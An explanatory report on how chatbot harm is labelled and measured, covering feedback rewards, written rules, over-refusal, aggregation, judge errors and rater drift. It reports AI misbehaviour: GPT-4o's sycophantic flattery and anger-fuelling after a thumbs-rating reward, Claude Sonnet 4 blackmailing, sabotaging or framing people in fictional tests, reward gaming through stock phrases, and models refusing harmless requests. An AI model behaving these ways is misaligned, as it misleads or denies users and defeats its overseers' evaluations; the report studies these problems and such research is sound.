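Developers have trained chatbots on people's own judgements of harm for years. For a 2022 project on a "helpful and harmless" assistant, Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model, choose between its replies, and decide for themselves what counted as harmful. These workers received the replies, so they were closer to affected users than most third-party raters are. But they were paid, and in the harmlessness part they were trying to provoke bad replies, so their choices probably reflect opinions about harm more than hurt feelings.

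Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from affected users. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these ratings more influence over ChatGPT by adding a reward based on them when it updated the GPT-4o model, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

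In a trial before the release, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse. This fits the simulated training by Williams and colleagues, but it doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs reward. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight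 to users' long-term satisfaction.

A written rule did not prevent the problem either. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI has since said it will add such tests.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes training models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs ratings, "love" reactions and whether the user continued the conversation. It concludes that these models' scores should not serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, and names four biases.

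One problem is delayed feedback. Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the model learns to give long answers instead of asking questions. A chatbot trained this way might give the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia a diet without first asking about eating disorders. Another problem is ending bias. People tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, when flattery and goodbyes are common. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern with hearts.

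The balance of positive and negative ratings also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. Finally, the models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. A model trained to predict felt harm could similarly learn that bereaved people are usually upset, and give a kind reply nearly the same score as a cruel one.

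Meta's team kept two of the signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, but used them only as extra scores when choosing which sample replies to train on. The main reward came from a reward model based on trained annotators' comparisons. That model strongly preferred one version that people then used less. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred the same version only 43.7% of the time, so a large gap between two reward models can be a warning sign.

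Some of a chatbot's habits don't come from the reward. The team removed emojis from the text its reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The team concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Training on written rules

Developers have to turn a written rule into examples or scores before a model can learn from it. In constitutional training, a model drafts a reply, criticises it against a list of written principles and rewrites it. The developers then train on the rewritten version. A model can also choose which of two replies better follows the principles, and developers can train a reward model on these choices without a human rater.

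With rule-based rewards, the developer splits a rule into small checks. Suppose the rule is that replies to bereaved people must acknowledge the loss and must not assign blame. An LLM judge checks each part, and the developer adds 1 point for an acknowledgement and subtracts 3 for blame. The reply to the woman whose father died would score −3 if the judge counted "he might well have lived" as blame. The developer can change these weights without collecting new labels, but the chatbot may learn to earn the point for acknowledgement by repeating one stock condolence.

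Developers can also train a model to reason about which policy rules apply to a request before it answers. This could help with unusual requests, because the model can consider what a rule is for. But none of these methods records anyone's reaction to a reply, so if the policy's writers overlooked a harm, the model probably will too.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns more from reasons than from correct actions alone. They put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. They then trained it on different sets of examples.

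| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situations, correct action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, correct action with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The researchers got examples with more reasoning by giving Claude extra instructions about ethics while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. The advice examples differed most from the test, because in these the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. They still worked as well as the largest set, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader behaviour check. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's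 account of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

The researchers also tried selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used at the time, but this worked even less well than selecting for correct actions. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. A reward model can be unreliable in situations that differ from those its training labels cover.

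This is indirect evidence about harm labels, since the tests concerned Claude's own misconduct in invented stories rather than replies that hurt people. The extra instructions may also have improved the examples in ways other than adding reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Still, the results give developers a good reason to keep policy raters' explanations, since a model can learn more from "violation, because the reply blames her for something she can no longer change" than from "violation" alone.

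### Models trained on checklists

Splitting a rule into checks can produce a model stricter than people who apply the whole rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) studied this with four invented rules. An item broke a rule if it had any one of three features.

| Setting | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or pictures on clothes; short shorts or skirt |
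| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive in appearance |
| Comments on a forum | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments. For each item, 20 people marked which features on a checklist were present, without seeing the rule. If a person ticked at least one feature, the researchers counted that response as a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then used the same checklist to give their reasons.

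Balagopalan and colleagues call the checklist labels "descriptive" and the direct verdicts "normative". The descriptive labels record factual features, not feelings, so they differ from what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation. Both groups were third-party raters, and nobody in the study reported being upset. The study compares two ways of applying a rule, so it doesn't show that felt-harm labels make models stricter.

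The checklist led to more violation labels in all four settings. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. The share was 63% among the meals that people with the checklist disagreed about most.

Part of the gap could come from the "any one of three" rule. If a rater had a 10% chance of wrongly ticking each feature, 27% of acceptable items would become violations. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people who had read the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 features less often. Telling the checklist group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone,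 though they did not test this.

The researchers then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct verdicts. The models trained on checklist labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations in every setting. Corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels reduced accuracy by about as much. The researchers kept all 20 labels for each item instead of taking a majority vote, so discarding minority views did not cause the gap.

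The raters all came from one crowdwork site. The gap may be smaller for ordinary material, because the researchers picked items for which at least one feature was arguable. The models are old and small by current standards, but a newer model trained on the same labels would probably learn the same strictness, since it is in the data.

Rule-based rewards similarly combine separate checks into one score. An LLM judge may not share people's reluctance to accuse someone, so the gap may differ in size. A developer can measure it by comparing the combined score with trained policy raters' direct verdicts on a sample of replies. Balagopalan and colleagues also recommend that dataset builders publish the exact question they asked raters.

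### Refusing harmless requests

Strict labels can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. A reward that only penalises rule-breaking replies can have the same effect, because a refusal rarely breaks a rule. To correct this, developers need separate labels for needless refusals.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 models that anyone can download. The table gives results for five of them on the OR-Bench test, which includes harmless prompts that look risky.

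| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), so a high refusal rate was not a sign of safety. Many of the models are small and old, and LLM judges labelled the replies, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems. The correlation also doesn't show that a developer can make a given model stricter without increasing its refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic reports that in coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often.

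Over-refusal can affect some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not produce anything that might seem discriminatory. A policy rater might decide that this refusal breaks no rule, but the person who wrote the message could easily feel insulted.

Leading models also refuse some legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* used 2,390 examples from a US college competition in defending computer networks and found that models refused legitimate requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 prompts about biological research. It counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals, so a high refusal rate in that test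 may come from a guard model rather than the main model.

Anthropic reports on the model and its classifiers separately. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless uses. Anthropic accepts this in exchange for a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. Anthropic also lists Claude Opus 5 among the recent models that refuse the fewest harmless requests.

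Labelling needless refusals seems to help reduce them. Annotators for *CharacterFlywheel* always recorded whether a reply was a needless refusal, and over 15 versions the share of these refusals in tests based on users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. The team changed much else in that time, so the labels may account for only part of the drop.

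## How does the choice of label change a measured harm rate?

Developers often judge whether training has made a system safer by comparing its harm rate (the share of outputs labelled harmful) before and after. But the rate also depends on who labels the outputs, how researchers combine the labels and how often the labels are wrong, so it can rise or fall while the system stays the same.

### How an aggregation rule can reverse a ranking

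Suppose the same five third-party raters say whether they object to each of 1,000 replies from chatbot A and 1,000 from chatbot B.

| Raters who objected | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 800 |
| 1 | 150 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 |

Researchers can turn these counts into a harm rate in several ways.

| A reply counts as harmful if | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
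|---|---|---|
| At least one rater objects | 30% | 20% |
| At least two object | 15% | 18% |
| A majority objects | 7% | 16% |
| All five object | 1% | 4% |

Chatbot A looks worse if a single objection is enough, and chatbot B looks worse under every other rule.

Counting a reply as harmful if any rater objects protects people whose reaction few others share. For 150 of chatbot A's replies, exactly one rater objected, and a majority rule counts none of those replies as harmful. But if one objection is enough, a careless click can make a harmless reply count as harmful.

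Careless clicks can't explain much of chatbot A's 30%, though, because the same raters made only 20 single objections to chatbot B. The researchers should check whether one person made most of the 150 objections. If so, that rater may be unusually strict or belong to a group that chatbot A often insults.

A majority rule protects the rate from careless clicks and from objections that most people would reject. It counts only replies that many people find harmful, and chatbot B produces more than twice as many of these as chatbot A. A third option is to report the share of all 5,000 answers that were objections, which is 11.2% for chatbot A and 13.6% for chatbot B. This share includes every objection but doesn't show whether the objections were spread across many replies or concentrated on a few.

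When only one of five policy raters flags a reply, either that rater misapplied the rule or the other four missed a violation. If a missed violation could be disastrous, as with instructions for making weapons, a developer could send every reply with at least one flag to a senior rater.

### Labelling errors when harm is rare

When harm is rare, even a fairly accurate labeller can give a measured rate that is far too high. Suppose careful review would find that 1% of a chatbot's replies break a policy. A guard model labels the same replies, flagging 90% of the violations (its sensitivity) and passing 95% of the permitted replies (its specificity). It would flag about 5.9% of all replies, nearly six times the rate found by careful review.

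Out of 10,000 replies, the guard model flags 90 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 permitted replies. The measured rate is 5.85%, almost six times the reference rate of 1%, and about 85% of the flags are false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula, which in terms of harm is

measured rate = reference rate × sensitivity + (1 − reference rate) × (1 − specificity)

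These errors also make improvement harder to see. If the developer halves the violations to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 5.85% to about 5.4%. With these error rates, the guard model's measured rate is too high when the reference rate is below one third and too low when it is above one third.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

reference rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

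The corrected rate here is 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%. But researchers have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity by having people check some of the labels, and small errors in these estimates can change the result a lot. An estimated specificity of 96% would give a corrected rate of 2.2%, and 94% would give an impossible rate below zero. To estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 7,300 permitted replies.

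Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and a method for deciding how many items of each kind to check. When a harm is this rare, nearly all the checked items should be permitted replies, because false alarms cause most of the error.

The method assumes that people agree on the right label or have a fixed way to settle disputes, which suits policy labels. With felt-harm labels from several raters, researchers must choose an aggregation rule before they can call any label an error, so they can't use the correction to decide whether chatbot A's rate should be 30% or 7%.

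Comparing two systems adds another problem, because a labeller may make different errors on each. Suppose chatbots C and D both have a reference rate of 1%. The guard model's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 95% for C and 97% for D, whose replies are shorter. The measured rates are then 5.85% for C and 3.87% for D. If the developer corrects both with the error rates for C, the result for D is below zero, and D wrongly appears much safer than C.

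Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, though the labels recorded whether exam answers were correct, not whether outputs were harmful. Fiedler measured the quality of LLM judges as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 means no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for different models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends checking and reporting the judge's quality separately for each system.

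### How raters' standards drift

Raters' standards can change as harmful outputs become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call purple dots blue. Participants who saw a steady share of blue dots did not change their standard.

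The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid them to be consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common, and participants called fewer dots blue. Other experiments used threatening faces and proposals for scientific studies. In the proposal task, which is the closest to rating AI outputs for harm, participants reviewed 240 proposals and rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones once clearly unethical ones became rare.

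Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are seriously harmful and another 10% are borderline. Raters flag all the serious ones and a quarter of the borderline ones, so the measured harm rate is 12.5%. The developer then halves the share of seriously harmful replies to 5%, but raters start flagging half of the borderline ones. The measured rate falls by only a fifth, to 10%.

Policy raters may drift in the opposite direction. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports an online repeat of the dot experiment, with and without feedback after each answer. As blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, participants without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, while those with feedback called fewer blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that participants with feedback became more cautious because they saw how many false alarms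 they were raising.

Third-party raters who report their own reactions get no such feedback, because their answers can't be checked against a rule. Policy raters often get it from supervisors or quality checks. In the example above, policy raters who became cautious and flagged only a tenth of the borderline replies would report a rate of 6%, which would exaggerate the improvement. In practice, policy raters probably get feedback on only some of their decisions, and often late. Neither study tested people who label AI outputs.

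Drift in either direction is an error for policy labels, because the rule has not changed, but it may not be an error for felt-harm labels. If a chatbot becomes kinder and its users then find a curt reply more hurtful than before, the harm rate still correctly shows how many people felt hurt, but it understates how much the chatbot's behaviour has improved.

The effect may not be universal. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite research that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also cite a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the examples of the rarer category covered a wider range. Evaluators might therefore reduce drift by including some extreme examples in every batch.

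Evaluators can detect drift by mixing the same 500 old outputs into each round of rating without telling the raters. If raters flagged 20% of these outputs in January and flag 26% in June, their standard has become stricter.

### When the policy changes

Revising a policy can change a measured harm rate. YouTube publishes a "Violative View Rate", the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its guidelines, excluding spam. Reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos to produce the estimate, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. A stricter policy on online gambling in early 2025 slightly raised the rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. YouTube had already cautioned in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that the rate might rise temporarily after a policy update. These notes are helpful,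 but "slight" is too vague for readers to know how much to subtract.

Relabelling a fixed sample shows how much a change of label alters the measured harm rate. Suppose a chatbot company tightens its harassment policy in the summer. It has kept 10,000 randomly chosen replies from the spring and draws another 10,000 in the autumn. The same policy raters then label both samples under both versions of the policy.

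| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Spring replies | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Autumn replies | 1.7% | 3.0% |

If the company published only the rate under the policy in force at the time, harassment would seem to have risen by half, from 2.0% to 3.0%. The rate fell when either policy is applied to both periods. The company can restate its spring figure as 3.4% and continue the series under the new policy.

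The raters should label the spring and autumn replies in a mixed order, so that any drift in their judgments affects both samples equally. The company also has to keep drawing new samples, because the spring replies won't include a kind of harassment that first appeared in the autumn. If privacy rules have forced it to delete the old conversations, it should mark a break in the series.

Relabelling with a language model is cheaper, but the model may not apply the new criterion. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same texts under three criteria: offensive wording, hostile intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. The models often gave a text the same verdict under the intent and instructions criteria when the two called for different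 verdicts. They also tended to flag mild, joking or quoted bad language that the wording criterion allowed.

Zhang and colleagues derived their correct answers mainly from another model's scores, so the exact error rates are uncertain. But the finding is consistent with the earlier test, in which DynaGuard's verdict usually stayed the same after researchers deleted the relevant rule. A company that relabels with a model should have policy raters check some of the outputs that the revision was meant to affect.

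A company can't relabel user-reported discomfort in the same way, because it can't go back and ask earlier users how they felt at the time. If it wants to change its survey question, it can ask a random half of its users the old version and the other half the new one for a while. It should also note later corrections in the data series, as when Instagram's researchers cut their figure for unwanted sexual advances from 24.4% to 13%.

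### When an LLM judge replaces people

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) shows how much a measured harm rate can change when a language model replaces human raters. The study compared models with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The raters were third parties, usually four per comment, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic.

By this standard, 7.6% of the comments were toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample. Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, flagged 57%. If a website switched from crowd raters to Haiku, its measured toxicity rate would almost triple without any change in its comments.

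Replacing the crowd's labels with Haiku's also reversed the trend in measured toxicity along a chain of replies. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level with the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points per level with Haiku's.

Haiku wrongly flagged deeper replies more often, mainly because they more often address another person as "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" or similar word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two-thirds of the distortion, while telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made it worse.

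Subtle rudeness that the crowd may have missed is unlikely to explain much of the pattern, because Haiku's false alarms rose just as steeply with the number of "you"s among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting.

Haiku also reversed the order of 16 of the 74 pairs of news sites that the crowd's labels clearly ranked by toxicity. The standard correction for error rates more than doubled Haiku's false rise with reply depth, to 2.02 points per level, because it assumes that errors are equally common at every depth.

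Agreement with the crowd was a poor guide to which model to trust. A version of Haiku that scored comments from 0 to 100 agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did (kappa 0.31 against 0.26), but its scores still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling.

Yue and Vance did not find the same problem with "you" in conversations between people and chatbots, but Haiku's labels still showed a smaller rise in unsafe messages over the course of a conversation than the human labels did. The share of unsafe messages rose by about 1 percentage point per turn according to the human labels, and by about half that according to Haiku's.

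An earlier study, *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), compared GPT-4's ratings of the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES-350 with those of 112 raters, who were also third parties.

| Who rated the conversations | Correlation with the average of all 112 raters |
|---|---|
| A typical single rater | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 |
| The average of three random raters | 0.72 |

GPT-4 predicted the group's view better than most individuals did, but not as well as three people together. Newer models may do better.

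GPT-4 passed 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe and flagged 21 that most raters called safe. Because these disagreements mostly cancel out, GPT-4's count of unsafe conversations is only 6 lower than the majority's, and the two harm rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, even though GPT-4 and the majority disagreed about 48 conversations.

Most of the 27 involved harmless-looking advice on subjects such as health or money, which raters often didn't want a chatbot to give. Most of the 21 involved stereotypes or neutral replies to hateful remarks. If a developer made the chatbot more willing to give advice, the harm rate based on raters' labels could rise while the rate based on GPT-4's labels stayed the same.

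GPT-4 also failed to predict which conversations Black, Asian or Latinx raters would find more unsafe than White raters would. It can't replace a survey of those groups, even if the overall harm rate it measures looks right.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested three models with three prompts each on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models did not consistently favour any demographic group. Their agreement with a rater depended much more on how far people disagreed about the text than on the rater's demographic group. The choice of model and prompt also affected agreement. LLM judges are therefore least reliable as substitutes for individual people on the divisive outputs where felt-harm labels are most informative.

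Yue and Vance describe a method that combines model scores with human labels. The scores help decide which comments people should label, and the human labels then correct the model's estimate. In simulations, about 1,000 human labels were typically enough to rule out Haiku's false rise, but precisely estimating the small decline shown by the crowd's labels would have taken more than 8,000.

### What a published rate must disclose

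A reader can't interpret "harm rate: 7%" without knowing how the evaluators produced it. The table shows the minimum information for two invented rates.

| | Felt-harm rate | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Who was asked | 2,000 randomly chosen users, of whom 900 answered | Trained policy raters employed by a contractor |
| What question | "Did this reply upset you?" | "Does this reply break the harassment policy?" |
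| How many raters | One per reply, the person who received it | Three per reply |
| Aggregation rule | None: the share who answered yes | Majority vote |
| Policy version | None, but the question has been the same since March 2026 | Version 4, in force since June 2026 |

Evaluators should report how many users ignored the survey, because upset users may be more likely to answer it. They should also state how they chose the outputs, since a test built from difficult prompts will give a much higher rate than a random sample of ordinary use.

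When several people rate each output, evaluators should publish how many outputs drew each number of objections, as in the first table for chatbots A and B. Readers can then apply whichever rule they think is right. Publishing the individual ratings would also show whether one rater or one group made most of the objections, but evaluators may have to withhold some personal details to protect raters' privacy.

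If a guard model or LLM judge produced the labels, evaluators should name its exact version and publish the prompt. They should give its sensitivity and specificity for each system they compare and say whose labels they used as the reference. They should also report both the raw rate and the corrected rate with its confidence interval. For the guard model in the earlier example, the raw rate would be 5.85% and the corrected rate 1%.

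## How can one evaluation use both labels?

An evaluator who reports both how often users felt harmed and how often replies broke policy still has to decide how to count a reply that hurt someone but broke no rule. Courts, companies and researchers have combined personal reactions with written rules in several ways. Few have tested these methods on harm from AI outputs, so most of the evidence comes from workplaces, social media and ratings of conversation quality.

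### Reports find problems and a policy decides them

In one design, the developer uses reports only to find outputs worth examining. It draws a random sample of reports, groups similar ones and has policy raters label the outputs. If the policy permits most of the outputs in a group, the developer considers amending the policy.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 reports includes 40 from bereaved people who say the chatbot blamed them for a death, and policy raters find violations in 3 of the 40 replies. The developer drafts a rule against assigning blame. Raters then apply the draft rule to the 40 replies and to 400 unreported replies to bereaved people. If they find violations in 35 of the 40 but also in 120 of the 400, someone has to read the 120. Some may be honest medical answers that the rule should permit, and others may have hurt people who never complained.

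OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it follows a similar process, modifying individual parts of its rules as it learns from real use and feedback. This description is not evidence that the process works.

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao et al., 2026) offers some evidence, although it measured how human-like replies seemed, not harm. Three experts scored 200 chatbot replies by intuition. Language models drafted rules to explain the scores, then revised the rules wherever an LLM judge applying them disagreed with the experts. Over ten rounds, the judge's agreement with the experts on the quality of replies rose from 65% to 87%.

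In one conversation, a user rejected the chatbot's attempts to talk for five rounds, and the chatbot replied that it would stop and quietly keep the user company. The experts rated this reply passable, but the judge rated it excellent because the rule rewarded relevant content whether or not the user wanted any. After the rule was revised, the judge also correctly scored a new conversation that had the same pattern in different words.

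The system kept a revision only if it also resolved other disagreements of the same type. That would be a sensible check on a harm policy too. But the 87% comes from the same replies that shaped the rules, so it probably overstates how well the rules work on new replies.

Users' judgements can also help a developer choose between two existing policies. Kraus and Kroll compared two models for screening questions to a company's assistant. The models agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.09). Of 7,795 questions, one model flagged 988 that the other passed, while the other flagged only 23 that the first passed. Participants judged only questions from the 988, so their judgements could settle which model to use but couldn't reveal problems among the 6,720 questions that both models passed.

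The main weakness of this design is that the sample excludes harms nobody reports, including most flattery and false beliefs. The company also decides which complaints justify an amendment. It could limit this discretion by publishing how many reports fell into each group and what it did about them.

### Requiring both labels

US workplace harassment law requires both a personal reaction and an outside standard. The Supreme Court case *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993) concerned Teresa Harris, a manager at an equipment rental company. The company's president often insulted her because of her sex and once suggested, in front of other employees, that the two of them go to a hotel to negotiate her raise. A lower court agreed that some of his remarks would offend a reasonable woman, but ruled against Harris because it found they were not severe enough to seriously affect her psychological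 well-being.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement and sent the case back. Under its test, discriminatory conduct breaks the law if a reasonable person would find the resulting environment hostile or abusive and the victim also perceives it that way. She does not have to prove psychological injury.

Applied to chatbots, a test of this kind would drop both kinds of disagreement.

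| | A reasonable person would object | A reasonable person would not object |
|---|---|---|
| The user felt harmed | Counts: a chatbot calls a user a worthless idiot | Dropped: a chatbot tells a graduate that his late father, who beat him, would have been proud |
| The user did not feel harmed | Dropped: a chatbot encourages a user to take drugs, and the user is pleased | Does not count: a chatbot gives a museum's opening hours |

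The Court reasoned that conduct no reasonable person would find abusive is outside the law's scope, and that conduct the victim doesn't perceive as abusive has not actually changed her working conditions. The second reason doesn't apply well to chatbots, because drugs can damage a user's health even if the user is pleased with the output.

Counting an output as harmful only when both labels mark it as harmful can also lower the harm rate considerably. In the earlier comparison of experts with a crowd on 350 chatbot conversations, this rule would lower the rate from the experts' 50% to 20%, because it would exclude the 34% of conversations that only one group objected to. The crowd were third-party raters, so the result could differ for affected users.

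The "reasonable person" standard is also much vaguer than a written policy. The Court listed factors such as how frequent and severe the conduct is, whether it is threatening or humiliating, and whether it interferes with work, but it required none of them. Justice Antonin Scalia complained that this left the decision to "virtually unguided juries", though he joined the opinion because he knew of no better test. Raters with so little guidance would probably rely on their own views, as the raters who saw only a short definition of hate speech did.

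Evaluators could use a detailed policy as the outside standard instead, but they would lose some of the test's flexibility. A court looks at all the circumstances, so twenty unwanted remarks may qualify where one would not. Raters who label one reply at a time can't account for such a pattern.

### A floor of rules with personal limits above it

The developer can write a short list of severe harms that no user may permit, such as help with making weapons. Each user then sets limits on everything else. The evaluation reports how often outputs break the developer's rules and how often they break the limits of the user who received them. Guard models that accept custom policies could check both.

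OpenAI has described a similar balance, emphasising "user and developer control, as well as guardrails to prevent harm" (quoted in Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*).

The common rules may be the easier part to apply. Lin and colleagues' system scores a reply zero if it contains a fatal fault, such as a safety breach, however good the rest of it is. Two LLM judges agreed with the experts on about 95% of decisions about fatal faults, but on only 82% to 86% of those about quality. The researchers had tuned the rules on these same replies, so both figures are probably too high.

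Personal limits depend on whether people can explain what they want. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people without programming experience build filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each participant first marked 100 comments to keep or remove, which gave the researchers an answer key for that person's filters. Participants then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods, in random order.

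| Method | What participants did | When they found it easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Marked more comments to train a small classifier | They recognised what they disliked but couldn't define it |
| Writing rules | Listed words and phrases to block, with exceptions | They wanted to avoid a specific topic or event |
| Prompting | Described unwanted comments to GPT-4 | They had clear but general preferences |

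Prompting had the highest average F1, 0.14 above labelling and 0.11 above written rules, mainly because it caught more of the unwanted comments. On average, participants came within 5% of their best F1 in the first five minutes of prompting.

Refining a filter was hard with every method. One participant asked GPT-4 to remove harmful descriptions and could not understand why it removed "Jessica is the best". Another pasted in an unwanted comment as an example, and the filter still let it through. Participants had no clear favourite among the methods, although they found labelling the least mentally demanding.

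The participants were mostly university students who imagined that they owned the video channel, so they were not affected users. They chose what to remove rather than reporting what hurt them. Newer models would probably follow their descriptions better, but a better model still can't apply a limit the user hasn't thought of. The graduate might not have thought to ban remarks about his father until he read one. Wang and colleagues suggest that future systems could propose prompts from examples a user has labelled, which would let the graduate set the limit after the first bad experience.

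A stronger objection is that personal limits cannot protect people outside the conversation. A man who wants to secretly read his girlfriend's messages will not set a limit against it. Defenders can reply that the common rules exist to protect such people and can ban help with secret surveillance even if the user wants it.

This answers the objection for severe harms but leaves a gap for smaller ones. A chatbot that persuades a man he owes his sister no apology breaks no rule about severe harm, and he may enjoy hearing it. If the developer banned every reply that might hurt someone else, the short list would become a full policy. A reasonable compromise is to let users decide only what they are willing to read about themselves. A user could allow crude jokes at their own expense but not help with humiliating a colleague. Protecting the man's sister would still require a rule about one-sided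 advice, which would be hard to write.

### Three verdicts on the same reply

Whether the chatbot's reply to the bereaved woman counts as harmful depends on the evaluation's design. She felt badly hurt, the policy rater found no violation, and two of five third-party raters called the reply harmful.

| Design | Is the reply harmful? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reports find problems and a policy decides | No, under the current policy | Enough similar reports to justify a rule against assigning blame |
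| Both labels required | No, if the policy or the raters' majority supplies the outside standard | Asking how a reasonable person in her position would react |
| Common rules with personal limits | No, unless she had set a limit that covers it | A limit she set beforehand |

If the developer amends the policy, it will protect people who are bereaved later, but the woman will already have read the reply. A personal limit could have protected her, but only if she had thought to set one within three weeks of her father's death. The limit might also have conflicted with her question about whether he would have lived.

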